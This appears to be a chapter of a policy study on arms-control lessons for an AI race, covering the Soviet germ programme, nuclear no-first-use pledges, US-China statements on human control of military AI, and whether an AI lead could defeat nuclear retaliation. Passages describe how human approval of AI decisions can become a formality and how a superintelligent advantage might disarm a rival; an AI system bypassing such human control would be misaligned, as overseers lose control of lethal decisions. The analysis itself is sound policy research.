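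Part of the explanation may be that the science had changed. Before 1969 both countries had bred more dangerous germs by traditional selection. After 1972 Soviet scientists turned to molecular genetics, hoping to make germs that would resist antibiotics, get past vaccines and escape detection. American officials had judged the weapons that existed in 1969, and a low estimate of a technology's value can become outdated as the technology improves. But in 1990 the Soviet stockpile still consisted of germs that had not been genetically modified.

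The American withdrawal even saved Soviet engineers some work. In the 1970s the United States declassified many documents from its old programme, and one Soviet bomblet closely resembled a design in them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. The article summarises a 2012 book by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, the fullest history of the Soviet programme.

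### Disbelief and opportunity

Soviet weapons scientists did not accept that the United States had stopped developing biological weapons. "We didn't believe a word of Nixon's announcement," Alibek recalled. He and his colleagues noticed that a small army medical unit had begun work at Fort Detrick, that former weapons scientists had joined it, and that it seemed to grow every year. The unit was developing defences against disease, but Biopreparat also had a peaceful official purpose, so its staff assumed that the American unit was a cover for weapons work too.

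In December 1991 Alibek joined a Soviet delegation that inspected Fort Detrick, Pine Bluff and the Dugway testing ground in Utah. He met two anthrax specialists at Fort Detrick, whereas the Soviet programme had two thousand. At Pine Bluff he found dust on the floor, cracked insulation on the tanks and an abandoned notebook from 1973. Biologists were studying how to prevent the rejection of transplanted organs in a building where workers had once filled bomblets with germs. Alibek concluded that the Americans had told the truth. The military members of the delegation disagreed, and one colonel stopped the bus to climb a water tower in search of evidence.

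Back in Moscow, the head of Biopreparat and a colleague attached a summary to the delegation's report claiming that the visit had proved the United States had a biological weapons programme. They sent it to the Kremlin, and the army's biological weapons directorate added a recommendation to continue offensive research. Alibek came to suspect that the most senior officials had known all along that there was no American programme, and had kept up the story to give their scientists a sense of urgency. If so, no amount of American openness would have helped, because the officials who interpreted the evidence had jobs that depended on the Soviet programme.

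Alibek joined the programme only in the mid-1970s, so his account is evidence of what its staff believed but not of what persuaded the leadership in 1971. His suspicion about senior officials is an inference from the quality of Soviet intelligence, which had found no real sign of American weapons work. Wampler thinks revelations such as the CIA's hidden anthrax probably helped to motivate the Soviet programme. Those revelations came out in 1975, more than three years after the expansion began, though they may have hardened opinion later.

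Soviet leaders may also have seen an opportunity. If they valued germ weapons highly enough, they had a reason to expand their program whatever the Americans did, like the states in the worked game when the winner's advantage is large. If Nixon was lying, they had to keep up, and if he was telling the truth, they could have the weapon to themselves. His renunciation could reduce their fear of an American weapon, but it did not reduce what they hoped to gain from their own.

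The purpose of the Soviet programme is still unclear, and Leitenberg and Zilinskas list it among the questions they could not settle. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) described a plan to follow nuclear strikes on American cities with plagues that would kill the survivors. Yet Leitenberg found that the spray tanks and bomblets the Soviet military produced could not reach the continental United States, apart from Alaska, and he found no evidence of a germ warhead for intercontinental missiles. He thinks the targets were Europe, NATO forces and China. The Soviet Union had nuclear weapons for all of these, so the American argument that germ weapons were redundant applied to it just as well, but its leaders evidently didn't accept that argument.

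### The false messages

American intelligence may have added to the disbelief. From 1965 the FBI and the army ran an operation to mislead Soviet intelligence about American chemical and biological research. After November 1969 they also sent messages through a double agent claiming that a secret offensive germ programme was continuing despite the president's promise. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. Garthoff (2000) gave an early account of the affair in *Polyakov's Run*, which is named after a Soviet general who worked as a double agent.

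Leitenberg has made two statements about the deception's effect that seem to conflict. In their book, he and Zilinskas wrote that the deception "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet anthrax work, as Bangor Daily News reported. They called it "a horrendous mistake", according to the Federation of American Scientists, which adds that it may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief. In his testimony two years later, Leitenberg concluded that the deception did not affect the Soviet decision to violate the convention on a massive scale. Both could be true, since a false report about American anthrax might have led Soviet planners to make more anthrax without being their reason for having a programme.

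The evidence for a large effect is thin. The Central Committee approved the expansion about six months after the messages stopped, so the timing fits, but no known document connects the two. Central Committee papers that researchers obtained in 2006 never mention the deception, but they date from 1986 to 1992 and so are weak evidence about a decision made in 1971. Leitenberg also relied on interviews with former officials and scientists, who may not have known what Brezhnev's inner circle had read. The strongest argument against a large effect is that the Soviet programme began in 1928, when no other country had one. The messages probably confirmed what many Soviet officials already believed, and they may have led the programme to put more emphasis on anthrax.

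Whatever their effect in Moscow, the messages undercut the costly steps Nixon had ordered. A rival has little reason to believe that destroying a stockpile ended a weapons program if its own agents report that production has moved elsewhere.

### How the programme came to light

Nixon had promised that American intelligence would keep watching other countries' programmes, but it learned little about them. In February 1971, officials conducting the first annual review of the policy called their intelligence on Soviet and Chinese programmes inadequate. Leitenberg and Zilinskas describe American intelligence on Soviet biological weapons work in the 1970s as meagre and often of dubious value.

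In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a weapons plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and spread through a residential area, killing at least 68 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak from the plant, but the convention gave them no right to visit it. They could have complained to the United Nations Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. The outbreak did not settle whether the Soviet Union was breaking the convention.

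The breakthrough came in October 1989, more than 17 years after the convention was signed, when the director of a major Soviet laboratory defected to Britain. During those years the United States had continued to see little value in germ weapons while the Soviet programme grew into the largest in history, and the convention had provided no way to discover that the two countries valued the weapons so differently. Britain and the United States confronted Moscow in March 1990. Between May 1990 and July 1991 their leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government as many as 15 times to close the programme. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it.

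Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted the programme in 1992 under American pressure, and on 11 April he signed a decree banning offensive research. He did not dismiss the officers who had run it. After further defections, the United States and Britain concluded that the work was continuing, and in September they got Russia to sign a joint statement promising access to the Defence Ministry's biological facilities. Russian negotiators stalled over the details until the talks ended in 1996. Foreign aid programmes did open the former Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites, where visitors could confirm that the work had become civilian. The three main Defence Ministry laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified in 2014, and by then the Russian government was again denying that the Soviet Union had ever had an offensive programme.

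## Pledges on military use, from nuclear no-first-use to human control of AI

Nixon gave up germ weapons and most of the means to make them. A government can instead keep a capability and promise to limit its use, which gives up less and is much easier to reverse. The best-known example is nuclear no first use, a promise to fire nuclear weapons only if an enemy has already done so. If rivals believe the promise, the state that made it can't use nuclear threats to win a conventional war or extract concessions in peacetime. Its weapons still deter a nuclear attack, but a lead in them gives it less power over other states.

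Nick Ritchie, a British scholar of international security, examined such measures in *Valuing and Devaluing Nuclear Weapons* (2013). He argues that a weapon's value comes from what officials, armed forces and voters believe about security, status and their country's place in the world, rather than being a fixed property of the hardware. A government can therefore devalue nuclear weapons by narrowing the purposes they serve, as a no-first-use pledge does. But if its leaders still treat the bomb as the ultimate guarantee of national survival, the pledge removes only a small part of the value. A pledge to limit military uses of frontier AI would probably have a similarly small effect, since those uses are only one reason for wanting it.

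### China's pledge and China's missiles

On 16 October 1964, the day of its first nuclear test, China promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons "at any time or under any circumstances". China gave up little by promising this, because the United States had thousands of warheads and a Chinese first strike would have been suicidal. China has kept the pledge in its official policy ever since.

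For decades, China's nuclear forces made its no-first-use pledge plausible. In the early 2000s, China still had only about 20 missiles that could reach most of the United States, and it normally stored their warheads separately. A government planning to strike first would hardly have accepted such an arsenal. Poverty and weak technology explain part of this restraint, but the arsenal stayed small long after China could have afforded a bigger one.

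American planners never relied on China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. They could not verify it, and they suspected it had unstated exceptions, such as a conventional attack on China's nuclear missiles. When China left the pledge out of a defence white paper in 2013, some foreign analysts wondered whether its policy had changed, until Chinese officials repeated the old wording.

China's nuclear forces have since changed more than the wording of its pledge. In 2021 independent researchers using satellite images found some 300 new missile silos in China's northern deserts. The Pentagon's 2025 assessment projected that China would have 1,000 warheads by the end of the decade, according to *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026). A bigger arsenal is compatible with no first use, since more of it would survive an attack and could be used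 to retaliate. But it also gives China options it used to lack, so outsiders can infer less from its forces and have to rely more on its promise.

### The Soviet pledge and its withdrawal

In June 1982 the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev made the same promise in a message to the United Nations. Western governments largely dismissed it as propaganda. The Soviet Union and its allies had more troops and tanks in Europe than NATO, which planned to use nuclear weapons first if it was losing a conventional war. If both sides had renounced first use, NATO would have given up its way of offsetting that advantage, while the Soviet Union would have given up very little.

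Soviet forces gave NATO little reason to reconsider after Moscow's 1982 pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. Nuclear artillery and short-range missiles stayed with Soviet troops in Eastern Europe. After German reunification, researchers found East German military records of exercises in which the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, used nuclear weapons early in a war. These exercises don't prove that the alliance planned to fight that way, and Soviet commanders were also working on ways to win without nuclear weapons. Still, no rival could have told from the forces that anything had changed in 1982.

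Russia dropped the pledge after 11 years, in its military doctrine of November 1993. By then the Warsaw Pact had dissolved and the Russian army was in decline, so the pledge was no longer easy to keep. Russia now needed the threat of first use for much the same reason that NATO once had.

### The American argument over sole purpose

The United States has never pledged no first use. Its debate has centred on a slightly different policy, "sole purpose", under which American nuclear weapons would exist only to deter a nuclear attack and, if necessary, retaliate for one. Unlike no first use, which limits when a president may fire, sole purpose describes what the weapons are for. Its supporters disagree about whether it would rule out firing first in every case, such as when an enemy is clearly about to launch.

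New administrations usually set out their policy in a document called a Nuclear Posture Review.

| Review | Role given to nuclear weapons | Position on the pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 2002, George W. Bush | Deterring a wide range of threats, including large conventional attacks | Neither adopted |
| 2010, Obama | A "fundamental role" of deterring nuclear attack | Sole purpose a goal for later |
| 2018, Trump | Deterring nuclear and non-nuclear attack, with possible use after "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks" | No first use rejected |
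| 2022, Biden | A "fundamental role" again, plus a narrow range of other very destructive attacks | Both rejected for the time being, sole purpose still a goal |

Joe Biden had supported sole purpose as vice president and as a presidential candidate. As president he decided against it, and his officials argued in the 2022 review that rivals were developing non-nuclear weapons capable of strategic damage. Allies had also lobbied against a change. Japan, for example, relies on the United States to deter a Chinese conventional attack, and the possibility that Washington would use nuclear weapons first is part of that protection. Even if a pledge reassures a rival, it can alarm allies, who may then want nuclear weapons of their own.

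These changes must have looked less important in Beijing or Moscow than in Washington. The stated role of nuclear weapons narrowed, widened and narrowed again, but the United States kept land-based missiles, submarines and bombers throughout. A Chinese planner who had taken the 2010 wording as a real reduction would have had to revise that view in 2018.

Joint statements by the nuclear powers have been even vaguer. In January 2022 the leaders of the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France declared that nuclear weapons should serve defensive purposes, deter aggression and prevent war, according to the text TASS published as *Совместное заявление лидеров стран ядерной "пятерки" о недопущении войны*. Seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine and began making nuclear threats to keep other countries out of the war.

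The five leaders also confirmed that none of them was aiming nuclear weapons at any state. The United States and Russia had agreed in 1994 to stop aiming their missiles at each other. But crews can restore a missile's targets within minutes, and no inspector could see whether the targets had been removed. Such a promise may calm public fears, but it barely changes what the weapons can do in a war.

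### From Lima to Shenzhen

The first American and Chinese pledge about military AI also concerned nuclear weapons. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. Neither had to give anything up, since neither had shown any wish to let software launch missiles. Biden's 2022 review already required a human "in the loop" for nuclear decisions, and in December 2024 Congress wrote a similar policy into the annual defence law. The commitment was newer for Beijing, and American officials had publicly asked for one earlier that year.

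A pledge can remove a rival's fear even if the state making it already planned to act that way. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that every nuclear power would keep launch decisions under human control. They think automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and cite the Soviet "dead hand", a system designed to ensure retaliation even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. If they are right, a statement by the two leading powers may have the least effect on the states with the strongest motive to automate.

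The understanding Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen two years later is much broader and much less well documented. They met on 19 November 2026, and the next day Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. The Straits Times also quoted him as saying that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that "no major military operation" should begin without a human being involved.

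The first rule covers a single drone choosing a single truck, while the others might cover only the order that starts a campaign. No written statement released after the talks included the agreement, VOA reported, so no text shows which version the leaders meant. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin did issue a joint declaration that day, but it doesn't mention AI, as Newsbomb's *«Ένας πυρηνικός πόλεμος δεν πρέπει να διεξαχθεί»* (2026) noted when it published the full text. They reaffirmed that nuclear war cannot be won and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but left out the 2022 language about defensive purposes and targeting. Putin acknowledged that the declaration would not force anyone to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

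Trump described his agreement with Xi more loosely. According to Frudd (2026) in *Bessent*, Trump told reporters that they would put in place some "joint guardrails" for AI and added that "whoever wins SI wins".

Chinese accounts are close to Bessent's version but don't confirm it. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), citing the state news agency Xinhua, reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should cooperate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. Xi was speaking about AI in general. He had used almost the same phrase at the White House in September, where he linked it to public well-being, according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*. In its summary of the Shenzhen talks, the Chinese government promised greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits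 Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

On 26 November a journalist asked China's Ministry of National Defense whether, after the Shenzhen meeting, it would welcome a visit by the American defence secretary. The spokesman replied that China was willing to work with the United States to carry out the two leaders' "important consensus", but did not explain what it contained, according to the ministry's transcript, *2026年11月国防部例行记者会文字实录* (2026).

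Xi may have accepted the military rule in private and preferred not to publicise it, or he may have made his usual general remark, which Bessent reported as something more specific. Either way, Xi would face almost no audience costs for breaking a promise that Chinese officials have not repeated in public. On the American side, Bessent has at least spoken publicly about the promise. He leads on relations with China, as Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* noted, but he does not command any forces.

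### What a human decision does to a lead

If both countries followed the rule, it would reduce the advantage of acting faster than an opponent. In an invented example, a headquarters without AI takes 60 minutes to respond to a threat: 25 to make sense of the sensor data, 20 to draw up options and 15 for a commander to choose one. AI cuts the first two steps to a minute each. The response then takes 17 minutes if the commander still makes the choice, compared with 2 if software makes it.

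Against an enemy without AI, the headquarters keeps about three-quarters of its advantage under the rule, saving 43 minutes instead of 58.

The rule matters more between two states that both have AI. Suppose the rival's weaker systems need 5 minutes for each of the first two steps.

| Time the commander takes | Leader | Rival | How much faster the leader is |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, software decides | 2 min | 10 min | 5 times |
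| 20 seconds | 2 min 20 s | 10 min 20 s | 4.4 times |
| 15 minutes | 17 min | 25 min | 1.5 times |

When both sides wait for a person, better software makes a smaller proportional difference to the total time. In this respect the rule shrinks the winner's advantage, W, and gives a government less reason to spend heavily on being slightly ahead. However, the leader still acts 8 minutes sooner in every row, so if those 8 minutes decide who fires first, the rule doesn't reduce the leader's advantage.

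A shared rule might also ease fear in a crisis. A government that expects an attack at machine speed has reason to let its own forces respond automatically. If it trusts that a person on the other side has to approve any attack, it can more safely wait and ask what is happening.

### What counts as involvement

The broadest version of the rule cannot literally hold today, because many warships carry rapid-fire guns that automatically detect, track and shoot down incoming missiles when a sailor would be too slow. Neither navy is likely to remove them. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observed that the governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough. Neither government has publicly explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it.

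Existing US and Chinese definitions leave both countries a lot of room to use autonomous weapons. A January 2023 Pentagon directive required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not require a person to approve each shot. China submitted its first position paper on regulating military AI to a UN conference on conventional weapons in December 2021, according to China Times' *陸外交部：呼籲各國在軍事領域 負責任開發、利用人工智慧技術*. But its 2018 paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons had defined them very narrowly, as weapons that operate without any human intervention throughout their task and cannot be stopped once started. Under that definition, a drone that finds and attacks targets on its own is not an autonomous weapon if it has an off switch.

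Even the Soviet "dead hand" launch system might satisfy a pledge of human control, though probably not in the way most people would want. In his history *The Dead Hand* (2009), the journalist David Hoffman described duty officers in a deep bunker who would make the final decision to launch after losing contact with Moscow, based on instruments reporting nuclear explosions.

Wider agreements have not set a stricter standard. More than 50 states have endorsed the American-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, but China has not. In the first version, from February 2023, the United States called for human control over all actions critical to nuclear decisions, but it dropped that passage from the final text in November. In late 2025, a year after the Lima statement, the United States and Russia voted against a UN General Assembly resolution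 on the dangers of using AI in nuclear command and control. Governments appear more willing to affirm human control in brief statements of their own than to accept detailed language from others.

### When the human becomes a formality

A person can approve every strike without exercising independent judgment. In March 2003 the operators of an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members, after the battery's computer wrongly classified the aircraft as a missile. The operators were fully in the loop, but British investigators found that they had been under pressure to react quickly and had learned to trust the system.

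The pressure grows with the number of decisions. In 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* quoted Israeli intelligence officers who said they had spent about 20 seconds on each target that an AI system called Lavender recommended in Gaza. The Israeli army disputed the account and said its analysts checked targets independently. If the officers were right, their approval was close to the case in the second row of the table, where nearly all the speed advantage remains.

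Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under wartime pressure unless governments clearly define which decisions must stay with humans. He also said there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start or escalate a war. Without such scenarios, negotiators would have to guess which decisions most need human control.

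The case of Stanislav Petrov shows what real human involvement requires. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles and partly because ground radar showed nothing. He had some time, a second source of information and enough doubt about the new system to reject its warning. An officer whose information about the battlefield all comes from one AI system has much less basis for rejecting its advice.

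Rendall and colleagues accept that delegating decisions to AI could make those decisions more rational, and a tired officer may not always judge better than software. But they warn that adversaries can manipulate today's systems, and that AI may miss things people grasp intuitively. Both problems are reasons to have a reviewer with independent information and enough time to use it. A state can appear to comply while still getting the full benefit of speed if it keeps the reviewer but shortens the review.

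### Nothing to photograph

A rival would find it very hard to verify a pledge to keep AI weapons under human control. Satellites could find China's new silos, but a drone that waits for human permission looks exactly like one that doesn't. The only difference may be a software setting, which an operator can change after the inspectors leave. The pledge resembles the promise not to aim missiles at each other, but it offers many more places to cheat because it covers the software in thousands of drones and command posts.

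The American and Chinese armed forces already have a rule that is far easier to check, a code of conduct for encounters between their ships and aircraft. Officers from both countries met in Shanghai between 18 and 20 November 2026, around the time of the summit, and reviewed how well both sides had followed the code that year, according to China's Ministry of National Defense. Each side sees how the other's pilots behave when they meet, so there is evidence to discuss. The understanding on AI has no comparable review, and outsiders can see little of what happens inside a command post.

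The public evidence is mixed. In September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the American secretary of war, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones, according to Frudd. In June Senator Mark Kelly had introduced two bills to preserve human accountability and judgement as the armed forces adopt AI, but Congress has not passed them. A law would be a better signal than Treasury Secretary Bessent's television interview, because a president who changed course would have to persuade Congress to repeal it or risk breaking it. The new command doesn't contradict the Shenzhen understanding, since autonomous weapons can still have human supervisors, but Chinese officers would probably pay more attention to the command than to the interview.

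### Keeping the rule in a war

States have broken stronger rules than this one in wartime. In a 1936 protocol, the United States and other naval powers agreed that submarines should not sink merchant ships without first moving the crew and passengers to safety. On 7 December 1941, within hours of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan.

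A pledge of human control would come under pressure sooner than a pledge of no first use. A state would want to use nuclear weapons first only in desperate circumstances, whereas requiring human approval slows every engagement the pledge covers. Jamming adds to the pressure, because a drone that loses the link to its operator can turn back, crash or continue on its own, and a commander who is losing will be tempted to let it continue. In Ukraine, both sides have fitted drones with software that guides them over the last stretch to the target when jamming breaks the link.

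Some rules on weapons do survive in wartime. The main powers in Europe entered the Second World War with large stocks of poison gas but did not use it against each other on the battlefield, largely because each expected the other to reply in kind. A similar expectation might protect a rule on human control of AI. If a state handed control of its forces to AI, a rival with comparable software could do the same within days, and the first state's advantage would soon disappear. But the threat of a matching response works only if the rival notices and has time to react, so the rule would be weakest in a short war that began with a surprise attack.

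A pledge can also put the state that keeps it at a disadvantage. In the example, a state with the better AI would take 17 minutes if it waited 15 for a commander, while a rival that let software decide would take 10. A military that suspects cheating will therefore want an automatic mode ready for emergencies, and the pledge will then hold only as long as nobody switches that mode on.

### Uses that the rule leaves alone

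Most of frontier AI's military value comes from work done before anyone decides to attack. AI can sort intercepted messages, plan the movement of fuel and spare parts, or design a better missile, while humans still make every military decision that follows. Bessent's wording leaves unclear whether a cyberattack counts as a major military action. The rule also does not restrict AI that speeds up AI research.

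Bessent did not present the agreement as a way to ease the AI race. According to Frudd, Bessent told CNBC that military limits and the race were "two very different" matters and insisted that the United States must stay ahead. A government can consistently hold both positions because the agreement covers one use of a technology that it wants for many others.

The gap is widest in nuclear strategy. Suppose an AI system learned to find the submarines that carry a rival's nuclear missiles and gave their positions to an admiral. The admiral could study the evidence for a week and the president could personally approve the attack, which would fully comply with the Lima statement and the Shenzhen understanding, but the rival could still lose its ability to retaliate.

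## Protecting nuclear retaliation against an AI lead

Secure retaliation means having nuclear forces that can survive a first strike and answer it. A state with such forces can resist a rival with much better AI, because invading it or threatening its survival would still be too dangerous. James Fearon, an American political scientist, gives North Korea as an example in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Its economy is tiny compared with those of the United States, China and South Korea, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares conflicts before the nuclear age to wrestling matches, which depended on size, strength and skill, and confrontations between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome.

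Protecting nuclear retaliation limits the winner's advantage, W. A loser that can still retaliate keeps its territory and its government, whatever else it loses. If AI took that ability away, the winner could demand almost anything. In a March 2025 essay for Lawfare, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argued that who builds advanced AI matters less than whether it breaks nuclear deterrence.

### How an AI lead might disarm a rival

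Rendall and colleagues cite Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, among other works, for the fear that an AI lead could let a state prevent a rival's nuclear retaliation. Aschenbrenner expects a state with superintelligence to find even the quietest submarines with better sensors, send tiny drones to sabotage nuclear forces from inside, and shoot down whatever the rival still launches. He compares such a lead to the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with far more modern weapons quickly routed Iraq's large army.

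In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe similar ways AI could undermine nuclear retaliation: detecting submarines throughout the ocean, pinpointing mobile launchers on land, and making missile defence effective. Any of these might give one state a "strategic monopoly". They think a state could gain overwhelming superiority in everything short of nuclear war even without such a monopoly. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, which takes the same position, concedes that undermining nuclear deterrence is "a high bar".

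*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the most detailed technical case, arguing that disarming a major nuclear power has always been too expensive rather than physically impossible. Radar satellites can sometimes detect the faint wake of a moving submarine, and they would also find mobile launchers. Laser satellites could detect a stationary submarine within about 200 metres of the surface in clear weather, and underwater drones could then follow it. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would shoot down the missiles that survived. If AI did most of the engineering, Pimpale thinks, the leading state could afford all this by the mid-2030s, while its rival would still pay as much as before for silos and submarines.

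The rival might also be too slow to respond. The United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025). If AI compressed decades of research into a few years, a fleet could become traceable long before its owner could replace it. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in the Cold War, when the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines for periods between the 1960s and the 1980s. The submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters near Greenland, Iceland and Britain.

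### Everything at once

A disarming strike would have to meet several conditions within minutes of each other. Most of them come from Pimpale's account.

- Warning: the rival must not have time to fire its missiles while the attacking warheads are still in the air.
- Submarines: the attacker must locate every submarine on patrol and destroy them all almost simultaneously. A single one can carry as many as 200 warheads.
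- Mobile launchers: the attacker must track each truck-mounted missile until a weapon hits it.
- Silos: their positions are easy to find, but destroying one takes almost a direct hit.
- Command: no surviving crew may receive an order to retaliate, or have standing instructions to do so without one.
- Leftovers: missile defence must stop whatever the rival still launches.

A leader must then be willing to give the order. Pimpale thinks more accurate, less powerful warheads could make that easier by cutting expected deaths from tens of millions to tens of thousands.

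### Why retaliation might survive anyway

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who wrote a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article on AI and nuclear deterrence, discussed these conditions in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Seawater is almost opaque to radar, so navies rely on sound, which the ocean distorts and masks with noise. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide underwater. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites, but the defender could jam those sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Fearon reports another suggestion that if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the great powers could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Qinghai Lake, out of reach of enemy forces hunting them.

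Many defences on land need no advanced AI. A state can hang netting over roads, build dummy launchers and move the real ones at night or under cloud. AI could also help the state hide its launchers. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, expects it to improve military deception, according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*.

Missile defence is harder still. Defenders have less than 30 minutes to find and hit the warheads, which travel at about 20 times the speed of sound among decoys that cost much less than interceptors. Even if the defence were perfect, a state could send its bombs by undersea drone or smuggle them in. In 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to attack airfields.

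Winter-Levy worries more about attacks on command systems, because AI already helps hackers and outsiders don't know how well these networks would hold up. Even a short delay could give an attacker time to hunt for submarines and launchers. But some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit. Each British missile submarine also carries a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may order a nuclear response. The commander opens it if the country appears to have been destroyed.

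Fearon mainly objects that nobody can rehearse such a strike. It depends on thousands of uncertain steps, and simulations would be only as good as the attacker's knowledge of a rival's most secret systems. Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI system to locate every Chinese nuclear weapon. If the system was wrong about one submarine, the country could lose dozens of cities.

Pimpale's figures also don't fully support his argument about cost. At the two aerospace companies he examines, research and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall to between a third and a half of today's level. The tenfold fall he expects would also require production and parts costs to drop by about 70 to 80 percent. In his example, an interceptor costs $10 million and the missile it stops costs $1 million. A tenfold fall in the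 interceptor's cost would make them equally expensive, and the attacker would gain the tenfold cost advantage he describes only after a hundredfold fall.

The sceptics can assess only the methods that people have thought of. Rendall and colleagues suggest that humans wondering how a superintelligence might disarm them could be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* warns that rivals may also fail to notice when AI has crossed a dangerous threshold. They would then start their countermeasures late.

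*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay posted on an online forum, takes the middle position that nuclear weapons mainly buy time. China could probably use that time to improve its forces with its own AI. Russia has many more warheads but almost no competitive AI, and smaller nuclear powers have neither advantage. Britain, for example, relies entirely on submarines and may have only one at sea. The sceptics have the better case about the United States and China over the next few years, while the AI gap between the two is months. Their case could be weaker if a country had a lead of many years over a small nuclear power.

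### The arithmetic of a few survivors

A hypothetical example shows how thorough a first strike would have to be to prevent retaliation. A state has 100 launchers with one warhead each. The strike has a 95 percent chance of destroying each launcher, and missile defence has an 80 percent chance of stopping each surviving warhead. Each warhead therefore has a 1 percent chance of getting through (5 percent times 20 percent). The chance that none of the 100 gets through is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, so the attacker has about a 63 percent chance of being hit at least once.

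| Launchers | Destroyed | Survivors intercepted | Chance that at least one warhead arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 80% | 63% |
| 200 | 95% | 80% | 87% |
| 100 | 99.75% | 80% | just under 5% |
| 100 | 95% | 99% | just under 5% |

To bring the risk of retaliation below 5 percent with the same missile defence, the attacker has to destroy slightly more than 99.7 percent of the 100 launchers. In Tan's formula, a nuclear first strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds (I + (1 − π)D) / π, where π is the probability that the strike prevents all retaliation, I is the attacker's loss from the strike itself, and D is the damage from retaliation. With I at 10 and D at 1,000, the prize must be worth about 1,760 against 100 launchers and about 6,500 against 200. If π reached 95 percent, a prize of 64 would be enough. Tan thinks the threat of retaliation would not restrain the winner of an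 AI race, because the winner would dominate every field, but this is disputed.

The example assumes that each launcher and each warhead survives or fails independently, but a successful attack on the command system would stop them all from being used. Suppose a cyberattack has an even chance of preventing every surviving crew from receiving the order to fire. The chance that a warhead arrives falls from 63 to 32 percent with 100 launchers and from 87 to 43 percent with 200. Even a thousand launchers couldn't raise it above 50 percent. Adding a backup channel that the attacker also has an even chance of cutting, independently of the main one, would raise the figure for 100 launchers to 48 percent, a larger increase than doubling the arsenal would bring.

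A single failure that affects all of the attacker's strikes can also ruin its plan. If there is a 10 percent chance that decoys have fooled its whole tracking system and every launcher survives, the risk of retaliation is at least about 10 percent, however accurate its missiles are. If the decoys did work, about 20 warheads would arrive.

Assuming one warhead each also favours the attacker. If a submarine with 200 warheads escapes and fires them all, about 40 would get through the same missile defence.

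### Protection as devaluation

A state that protects its nuclear retaliatory forces lowers the value of a rival's AI lead. It can do this without concessions or promises from the rival, and without inspecting the rival's laboratories. This is a large advantage over relying on the rival's pledge of human control, which the state would have to take on trust.

| Measure | What it prevents | What a rival can see | How easily the state can undo it |
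|---|---|---|---|
| More mobile launchers, with some always on the move | A strike that catches them at their bases | Some vehicles and bases | Easily, by parking them |
| Backup communications | One cyberattack silencing every crew | Very little | Easily, but with little reason to |
| Decoys | Confident targeting | Many objects, but not which are real | Easily |
| Agreed limits on missile defence | An attacker mopping up the survivors | Interceptors and large radars | By withdrawing, then building |

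Mobile launchers protect a country only if they leave their bases. Pimpale notes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that China and Russia normally keep many of theirs at base and disperse them in a crisis. A surprise attack would therefore come while those launchers were still close together. The United States has no road-mobile launchers for its intercontinental missiles because, Winter-Levy says, the public would find them too alarming.

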